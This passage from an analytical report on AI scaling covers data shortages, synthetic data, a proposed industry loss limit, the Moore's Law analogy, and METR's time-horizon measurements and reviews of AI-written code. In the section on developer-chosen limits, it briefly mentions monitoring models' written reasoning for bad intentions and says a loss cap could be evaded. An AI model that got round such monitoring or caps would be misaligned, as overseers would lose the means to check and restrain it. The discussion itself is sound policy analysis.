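The simplest response to a data shortage is to train on the same text for several epochs, or full passes through the data. Chinchilla's formula doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula that counts repeated text as a smaller amount of new text. Each repetition helps less than the one before, and even endless repetition of a fixed text is worth only a limited amount of new text.

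Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, go further and allow repetition to do harm. They separate the number of unique examples, D, from the total number of examples the model sees, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

- E is again the floor, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing.
- a/N^α is the penalty for a small model, as in Chinchilla.
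- b/T^β is the penalty for too little training, which shrinks even if the examples are repeats.
- c × N^γ/D^δ is the penalty for overfitting, which means that the model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. It grows with the size of the model and shrinks only with new data.

More compute can reduce the first two penalties but not the third. Any fixed stock of text therefore has a best model size, and models above that size do worse even with unlimited training. In a small test with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

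The researchers tested their formula against five others on nine sets of experiments, using each to predict the results of runs with more compute or more data than those used to fit it. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. This is good evidence for the formula's shape, although the penalty for overfitting depends on how developers train their models.

Chen and colleagues show how much training methods matter when data is limited. They trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens and compared two ways of using extra compute. The first enlarged a standard network and adjusted its weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and is the usual remedy for overfitting. The second sent the text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. Repeating the layers matched the standard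 network's best loss with 2.2 times less compute. But leading models train on trillions of tokens, and nobody has published a similar comparison anywhere near that scale.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training data. This works best where a program can check the result, because they can then keep only the correct attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself. Meta used synthetic data in Llama 3.1 to improve its handling of long documents, foreign languages and software tools, all areas where good human examples are scarce or expensive.

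If synthetic data worked for ordinary text, the extra compute needed to produce it would be manageable. Epoch AI considered a new model trained with ten times the compute of the model that writes its data. The writing model has about a third as many parameters, but it has to reason step by step to produce good enough text, which takes ten times the usual compute per token. Generating a token normally takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes about 6, so writing the data would take about as much compute as training on it. Synthetic data would therefore double the compute for a run, which would delay the trend by roughly five months at recent growth rates.

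The main danger of training on synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output stagnate or get worse. Zou and colleagues' theory that models learn common patterns first suggests when this should happen. A model rarely produces patterns it hasn't learned, so its text contains fewer rare facts and expressions than the human text it was trained on. A successor trained only on that text can't recover them and loses still more. Collapse is therefore most likely when synthetic text replaces human text over several generations without filtering. If developers keep the human text and add only checked output, the checking adds information that the model lacked.

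It is still unclear whether synthetic data will be enough outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI argues that judging a story or research paper is usually easier than writing one, so models could also check text that no program can grade. But it warns that an imperfect judge limits quality, and more compute can't raise it past that limit. It found the evidence mixed and left all synthetic data out of its estimates. Synthetic data is therefore most plentiful in subjects that already suit reinforcement learning, which would make models' abilities even more uneven.

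### Limits that developers might choose

So far, this section has assumed that developers want to grow as fast as they can, but they could also agree to stop at some point. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that the leading companies commit to a shared limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a predefined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The companies would then set the next limit.

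Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be, but he wants companies to agree on how to test models with losses of 0.68–0.70 before anyone uses them. OpenAI has already reached a loss of 0.76, so a limit just above 0.70 would start to restrict companies within a step or two of the present models.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it also covers gains from more efficient pretraining. If a company learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a cap on compute permits a much stronger model than the cap's designers intended. But a limit on loss misses gains from later training and longer reasoning. It would also be easy to evade as long as the test text is all code, because a developer could leave some code out of pretraining, record a higher loss and teach the model to program later.

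A temporary pause would affect the trend less than its length suggests. If compute grows fivefold a year, a three-month pause would leave it a third below the trend. But chip production and construction would continue during the pause, so developers could restart with larger clusters and recover much of the loss.

### Which limit could bind first

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI predicted that power would be the first constraint to limit the largest training runs, followed by chips. Evidence since then suggests a slightly different order, ranking each constraint by how soon it could slow those runs after developers have tried the obvious workarounds.

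1. **Run length, around 2027.** Developers gain nothing by training for longer than about nine months, and no supplier can change that. The effect is modest, since they can still add chips.
2. **Chip production, 2027 to 2028.** Once runs stop lengthening, the fivefold trend requires 3.6 times as much computing power each year, and production is growing 2.5-fold. A company can outbid its competitors for a while, but it also needs chips to serve customers, whose demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply in May 2026.
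3. **Power and permission to build, from about 2029.** Power at the largest site has grown about 2.3-fold a year, close to what the trend requires once chips' rising efficiency is taken into account. Many of the sites for 2028 are already under construction, so grid delays and new laws would mostly affect the ones after them.
4. **Money, around 2029 or 2030.** This date is the least certain. Spending has already outgrown the large companies' cash flow, and a loss of confidence among investors could move this limit to the top of the list, while high revenue could remove it for years.
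5. **Human text, gradually from now until about 2030.** The best text may run out before any other resource, but developers can repeat it, add images or pay for synthetic data. The shortage therefore makes each improvement more expensive and is unlikely to stop growth at a particular date.
6. **Latency, after 2030.** Delays between chips may waste some compute from about 10²⁸ FLOP, but the estimates of a hard wall are all at least 100 times higher.

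This order leaves out a shared limit on loss because it would depend on an agreement that doesn't yet exist. If companies adopted a limit near 0.70, it could restrict scaling before any of the six does.

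## The comparison with Moore's Law

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do calculations) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Engineers have forecast limits to this growth for decades, and many of the dates they gave passed without a halt. People who expect AI scaling to continue often cite that record.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore looked for the number of components per chip that would minimize the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The number that minimized cost was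 about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore's forecast was off by only a factor of two. By 1975, Intel, which Moore had co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components (IEEE Spectrum, *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*). *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divides the growth in chip complexity since 1959 among its causes. By Moore's annual doubling rule, complexity had grown about 65,000-fold, or 16 doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

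Moore thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together supplied about 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980. Growth did slow to that rate, but it did so almost at once and partly for a different reason. According to Mollick (2006), Moore had based his reasoning on a new type of memory chip, which failed because natural background radiation caused errors in it.

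Later writers changed both the rate and the quantity. The popular version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, comes from another Intel executive, David House. Mollick fitted data on 43 memory chips and found that density doubled every 26 months. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every 26 months by about 25. Anyone who claims that Moore's Law held for fifty years has to specify which version they mean.

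### From observation to target

Mollick argues that competition helped keep the industry on pace with Moore's Law. Around 1980, American companies tried to get ahead by using next-generation techniques in their current memory chips, and most ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By the time the American chips arrived, the Japanese companies had driven down costs and prices through mass production. Before foreign competition, the same delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips.

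Chipmakers also depend on many suppliers, whose machines and materials have to be ready at the same time. From 1993, the US industry published shared roadmaps of what it expected each generation of chips to require. A supplier that believed the roadmap had a reason to invest early enough to meet it, which made the forecast more likely to come true.

AI companies have no roadmap of that kind, but they also expect their competitors to keep growing and invest accordingly. This expectation can sustain growth in spending and chips for a while, but it can't guarantee what the extra compute will achieve.

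### How the law outlived Dennard scaling

In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described how chips improve when a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together. If both fall to 70% of their previous values, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each one switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses about a third of the energy per switch, so it draws half the power. The whole chip therefore needs no more power than before.

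This stopped working in the early 2000s because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. The leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the threshold voltage, which is the voltage at which a transistor turns on. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and that the supply voltage has fallen slowly, if at all, since chips with 130-nanometre features. If the supply voltage stays fixed, the same shrink and the same increase in speed double the chip's power.

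Designers stopped increasing the clock frequency of processors, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, in 2007, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). In the same year, a new insulating material in the gate, the part of a transistor that switches it on and off, allowed manufacturers to keep shrinking transistors.

Transistor counts continued to grow at the old rate. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and one of its server chips had over 5 billion in 2014, according to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*. That is 21 doublings in 43 years, but the later doublings brought smaller gains. Energy efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up only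 the programs that can divide their work among them.

### The argument from analogy

The argument for doubting predictions of an end to AI scaling has three premises:

1. Progress in chips followed a regular trend for about fifty years.
2. Experts repeatedly predicted that it would end soon, and they were wrong.
3. AI scaling resembles chip progress in the respects that made those predictions fail.

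Sceptics use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats his 2022 warning that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, "much like Moore's Law." He also quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, making the same point. They are right that scaling laws are observations, but the comparison doesn't show when the trend will end. Moore's Law lasted half a century, so it is a poor example to support a warning that scaling will end soon.

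Transistor counts did grow regularly, though the record makes the growth look neater than it was. Mollick notes that Moore's 1975 chart has no points between 1965 and 1968, because Moore plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make and found none in those years. Moore's co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in 1977 and presented it as the history of chip complexity in general.

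Some warnings about the end of Moore's Law were false alarms. In the late 1970s, the industry expected photolithography, which uses light to print circuits, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, but manufacturers still use it. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, quotes the industry's roadmaps on a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions. In 1999, the planners thought this wall could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2003. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016) relayed a report that the next roadmap would acknowledge that the law was nearing its end. That roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021, according to MIT Technology Review. Manufacturers have since introduced denser chips, although the size in a generation's name no longer matches any real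 dimension.

But other warnings were right. In *Clock Rate versus IPC*, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues predicted in 2000 that the performance of conventional processor designs would grow more slowly, partly because clock rates were improving less. Forecasts that extrapolated past trends were less accurate. By 2002, clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months for about 15 years, and extending that trend gave about 10 GHz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. Most processors were still below 4 GHz that year. As late as 2006, the industry's roadmap projected 20 GHz for 2012. Its planners didn't add the limit on power to their reasons for expecting slower growth in clock speed until 2007, a delay that a companion to the comment on the Red Brick Wall describes as surprising.

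Premise 2 is therefore true of transistor counts but false of clock speed. In 2002, the two trends looked equally dependable. Moore's Law is the famous one because it continued to hold, so choosing it as the comparison for AI assumes part of what needs to be proved.

The reasons for predicting a limit are a better guide to whether it will hold than the number of earlier predictions that failed. The alarm about photolithography proved false because engineers could improve the method. The limit on threshold voltage came from the physics of leakage, which Dennard's paper had already identified in 1974. Engineers found ways to use more transistors, but they didn't find a way to restore the old gains in speed. In AI, the 2024 claim that progress would stall because text was running out resembles the photolithography alarm, since companies could turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.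 Limits on what anyone can spend are more like the limit on threshold voltage.

### Where AI scaling differs

Moore's Law describes growth over time, so its counterpart in AI is the growth in training compute or test scores. A scaling law relates inputs to loss, so it is more like Dennard's rule, which describes what designers gain from shrinking transistors by a given amount but does not predict when they will do so. Dennard's rule failed after about thirty years, but transistor counts kept doubling. If the comparison holds, AI progress could also continue after a particular scaling law fails, though the same inputs might bring a different or smaller benefit.

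Training compute has also grown much faster than Moore's Law. Doubling every two years means multiplying by 1.41 each year, and the speed of AI chips has grown at the same rate. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Over six years, Moore's rate gives a factor of 8, while the AI trend gives a factor of more than 15,000. The difference, about 3.5-fold a year, must come mainly from more chips and longer training runs. If only chip speed kept growing, at Moore's rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take 6.6 years instead of 1.4.

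Most of that extra growth requires more spending. Chipmakers made a fixed product cheaper, as the price of a transistor fell from about $30 in 2015 dollars to around a billionth of a dollar. The cost of a new generation of chip factories did double about every four years, but the cost of the largest training runs has recently been growing about 150-fold in the same amount of time. At that rate, the 2035 successor to a $1 billion run of 2026 would cost almost $80 trillion, more than twice the present annual output of the United States. The industry can't stay on that trend for another decade, no matter how many earlier predictions about chips were wrong.

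Chip progress also required a growing research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is growth of about 7% a year from 1971 to 2014. Progress stayed steady because the research workforce grew fast enough to offset falling research productivity.

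The same may be true of AI. Epoch AI's estimate that training methods improve threefold a year comes from a period when companies were rapidly adding researchers and compute for experiments. If new methods get harder to find, the rate will fall once those inputs grow more slowly, unless AI systems can do much of the research themselves. The history of chips suggests that a growing research effort can sustain a trend for decades, but the effort on chips grew 7% a year, which is much easier to keep up than several-fold growth in experimental compute.

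A transistor count also doesn't measure how useful the transistors are. By 2015, manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but few chips came close, largely because designers hadn't kept up. Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed in 1999 that usefulness grows only with the logarithm of technology, so that exponential growth in memory or speed produces only linear improvement for the user. His proposal closely resembles Altman's claim about intelligence and resources, and both need evidence from outside the trend itself.

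### Wright's law

Another way to forecast costs is to tie them to production. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, Wright's law is

c = c₀ × x^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, x the total number produced so far, c₀ the cost of the first unit and w the speed of learning. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of x, w is 0.32.

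Wright's law and an exponential trend over time give the same cost forecasts as long as cumulative production grows exponentially at a steady rate. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling lowers costs by 20%. Costs then fall about 10.6% a year, and a forecaster who extrapolates past costs without production data will predict the same decline for next year. If growth slows and the next doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 5.4% a year, while the trend over time still predicts 10.6%.

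*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and other formulas on 62 technologies by fitting each formula to the early part of a technology's record and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but a simple exponential trend over time was nearly as good, because production had usually grown exponentially. The test therefore supports extrapolation mainly when production grows at a steady rate. The important case for AI is when growth in compute slows, and a forecast based on inputs is then safer than one based on time alone.

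In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond asked how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They used data on 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady average decline. In the simplest version, the typical error of a forecast is

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the random variation from year to year, τ is how many years ahead the forecast reaches, and m is the number of years of data behind it. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it soon dominates when the record is short.

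A ten-year forecast has a typical error of about 3.5σ when it is based on 40 years of data, and about 7.1σ when it is based on two and a half years, which is roughly how long AI capability scores have been rising at their current rate. For a two-year forecast, the errors are much closer, at 1.4σ and 1.9σ. These figures assume that the average rate never changes, so they don't account for breaks like the one in clock speed.

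### The price of a fixed AI capability

The closest AI parallel to the falling price of a transistor is the price of getting a model to do something earlier models could already do. Both are prices for a fixed product, whereas the cost of the largest training run is the price of a better model each time. But researchers disagree about whether to measure the price of a fixed capability per token or per task.

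In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated how quickly the price per token had fallen for the cheapest model that reached a given test score. The decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues later measured the cost of running the whole test, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and found a decline of about 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of the difference comes from reasoning models, which may have a low price per token but use many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold and a model uses 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

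A price index based on tokens can also err in the other direction, rising when the same result has become cheaper. In the comparison on hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI's reply to Ord, the newer model's price per token was almost three times as high as the older model's, but the total cost fell to about a third.

Price per task at a fixed level of success is a better measure than price per token for the comparison with chips, because customers want finished work. Even by this measure, AI has become cheaper much faster than transistors did. The measure leaves out the newest abilities, so Ord's concern about their cost could still be right.

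The AI price record covers only a few years, and test scores are a weaker standard than transistor counts. Models with the same score may differ greatly on work outside the test, whereas transistors from different years do much the same thing. Some of the fall in prices may also come from companies cutting their profit margins, which they can't do indefinitely. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributed a roughly threefold annual decline in prices to better algorithms.

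### When extrapolation is sound

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, but argues that it fails for tasks they can barely do or can't do at all. As evidence, he reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't mention answering questions, programming or mathematics, so anyone extending its trends would have missed the abilities that mattered most nine years later.

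Erdil would start instead from the human brain, which proves that a system with the brain's resources can do the work. Ray Kurzweil used a version of this method in 1999, when he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's Law to predict human-level AI in 2029. In Erdil's view, developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

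To estimate when they might find one, he assumes that the total compute needed for the search is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The lower figure is roughly the most the field could have used so far, and the upper one is a physical limit on the computation in evolution. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of those 15 ranges, giving a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true probability is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

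The calculation is explicit, but the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search could take at most 10³⁶ FLOP, the same reasoning would give 50% before the discount. The calculation also has no series of past results to check it against. Erdil has shown that extrapolation can miss new abilities, but forecasters can't yet use his alternative to predict with much confidence when those abilities will appear.

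Extrapolation is most reliable when people have measured the same quantity in the same way for longer than the forecast period, and when the causes of the trend can continue. A forecaster can reasonably extrapolate next year's price for a test score that models already reach, but not the cost of training in 2035, because the money would run out first. For work that models can't yet do, there is no trend to extend, and a forecaster has to consider how that work differs from the tasks on which models have improved.

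## How real work differs from test tasks

METR, a non-profit research institute, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Many forecasts rely on its chart of these "time horizons." Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Time horizons are measured in hours of skilled human work, a more familiar unit than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But these are hours spent on test tasks, and an hour of ordinary work can be much harder for a model.

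### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than usual, as the length of the task.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code. A program scores the attempts, and METR counts each as a success or a failure.
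3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a task of about an hour, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

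The curve is

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

- p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is the length of the task.
- h is the model's 50% horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%.

For a task of length h, the part in brackets is zero, so p is 50%. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a tenth when the curve is flatter, with a β of 0.6.

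A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements.

### The trend and its margin of error

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days. Growth has since been faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three to four months after that.

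The most recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure is 5 hours, the time horizon was doubling only every eight months after GPT-5, and there was no recent acceleration. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is.

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it has few of them left. METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR has been working on more realistic tests, and Naam cites METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 as part of that effort.

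Equal numbers of doublings in METR's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 fell within the easy range. The growth since o1 did not, so this flaw in the scale can't explain why the horizon has been rising faster.

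### What makes a task messy

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents did worse on tasks that seemed "messier," so they defined 16 factors and gave each of the longer tasks (a minute or more) one point for every factor present. The factors fall into four rough groups:

- **Unclear success.** The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it. No program can do all the scoring, the scoring rules are partly hidden, or the result has to serve a purpose that the instructions don't spell out. The agent has no ready way to check its answer as it goes.
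- **Costly mistakes.** The agent can use up a resource that it can't replace, can't easily return to the starting point, or could easily make an early mistake that permanently lowers its score.
- **A changing environment.** Things change even if the agent does nothing, and it is hard to tell which changes the agent caused. Opponents exploit its weaknesses, or it has to coordinate several things in real time.
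- **Unfamiliar demands.** The agent has to find information it couldn't have known beforehand, or deal with an unusual constraint. It may also have to build its own tools, or even improve its own general abilities.

The tasks in METR's test scored 3.2 for messiness on average, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper, a common kind of professional work, would score between 9 and 15.

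Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what task length alone would predict. That relation can't hold far beyond the range of scores in the test. A research paper with a score of 12 is almost nine points messier than the average test task, and subtracting 8 percentage points for each point would give many models a success rate below zero.

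Kwa and colleagues also read agents' failed attempts. The agents often couldn't tell whether their solution was right unless they had a test to run, and they rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a piece of software, but the agents typically guessed how the software worked and opened the file only after an error.

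Making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for a model. The researchers took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report name in the question, found nothing because the file's name was slightly different, and guessed. When the question gave no name, it searched more widely.

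### A fixed gap or a slower rate

Forecasts depend less on how far models are behind on messy work than on whether they are improving at it as fast as on test tasks. Suppose the horizon on test tasks is 10 hours and doubles every six months. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways messy work could be harder. A 160-hour task is about a month of full-time work, and a 1,280-hour task is about eight months.

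| | Time until 160-hour tasks | Time until 1,280-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| Messy work with an eighth of the horizon but the same doubling time | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| Messy work with the same horizon now but a doubling time of 12 months | 4 years | 7 years |

A fixed gap delays every milestone by a year and a half, while a slower growth rate causes a delay that increases from 2 years to 3.5 and would keep increasing. Kwa and colleagues make a similar calculation from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. If the past trend continued, models would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years after o1. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, and halving the growth rate would add 4.8.

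Their evidence on messiness favours a fixed gap. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the test. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off. A later study, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, found growth generally similar to a doubling every seven months across nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving.

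This is the best reason to take the trend seriously outside programming, but it comes entirely from benchmarks. Even the messier half of METR's test tasks were fairly tidy, so an equal rate of improvement on them doesn't establish that AI will improve as fast at writing research papers or handling legal negotiations.

A fixed gap can also be large. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If models' horizon in some field is a hundredth of their horizon in software and doubles every seven months, it will take almost four years to reach today's software level.

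### What a 50% success rate means

A firm that hands a task to a model usually needs better than even odds of success, so the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters. The simplest assumption is that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, an idea Ord explored in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This is the same formula as for radioactive decay with a half-life of h. The chance is 80% when t is 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

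In late 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a record at the time. If the risk of failure were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long, or about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

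The next table compares the success rates implied by a constant risk of failure with those from a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two measured horizons.

| Length of task | Constant risk of failure | Curve through the measured horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 18% | 37% |

Opus 4.5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would imply, and the curve suggests that it succeeded more often on long ones. This makes sense if tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The model can do every step of some ten-hour tasks but can't do one of the steps in some half-hour tasks.

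METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a second attempt will fix half of the failures. Users may safely give the model hours of work if they know which tasks it can do, but without that knowledge they can't rely on it even for half an hour of work.

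The ratio of 0.09 probably exaggerates the mismatch. METR measured Opus 4.5 before correcting a regularisation mistake in March 2026. Regularisation stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely, but too much of it usually makes the curve too flat, which pushes the 50% and 80% horizons apart. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's corrected horizons for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. But in METR's earlier measurements, Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, a ratio of about 0.17 to 0.25.

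Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that didn't reason at length, while a reasoning model stayed relatively stable over 100 turns. An error rate that rises after mistakes would make success fall faster on long tasks, so it can't explain why the curve for Opus 4.5 is so flat.

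### Passing the tests and being accepted

Automatic scoring leaves out much of what people want from a piece of work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. They often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use because it had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

METR (2026) studied the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. An AI solution counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. The Decoder reports that four developers who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI contributions as they would any proposed change. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests.

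Reviewers don't always agree about human work either, so METR also had them judge code written by people and adjusted for the inconsistency. The reviewers rejected AI code for reasons including poor quality and damage to other parts of the program, according to a summary on daily.dev. Some of the AI code didn't perform its main function, although it had passed the tests.

METR doesn't claim that this is a basic limit on what the models can do. The agents got only one attempt, while a human developer would revise the solution after reading the reviewer's comments. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Still, a company that expected to use every passing solution would have overestimated the agents' usable output by a factor of two.

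The study also gives some evidence that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than the automatic scores, although METR regards this as a weaker finding. It points in the opposite direction from the comparison of messier and tidier tasks, and it is based on human judgement of whether work was good enough to use. Naam also sees a widening gap in figures on live work inside OpenAI.

### Context and the developer trials

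The people METR times for its benchmark are skilled, but they have never seen the project before. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this slows them down, using real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the developers who maintained the code. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while three AI models failed in all their attempts, about 30 in total.

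METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of an experienced employee's time. This conversion is very rough because it rests on four issues that took maintainers 20 minutes or less. On longer tasks, newcomers probably spend a smaller share of their time getting to know the project.

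Checking a model's work also takes time. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a solution. If half of the solutions to a five-minute issue are good, a maintainer has to review two on average, which takes seven minutes, longer than fixing the issue personally. For a four-hour issue, using the model would save three hours even if each of the two reviews took half an hour.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced open-source developers faster. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI, so differences between tasks or developers should have averaged out. The developers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor, according to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026). Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers believed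 that AI had made them faster, according to Bowley's *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

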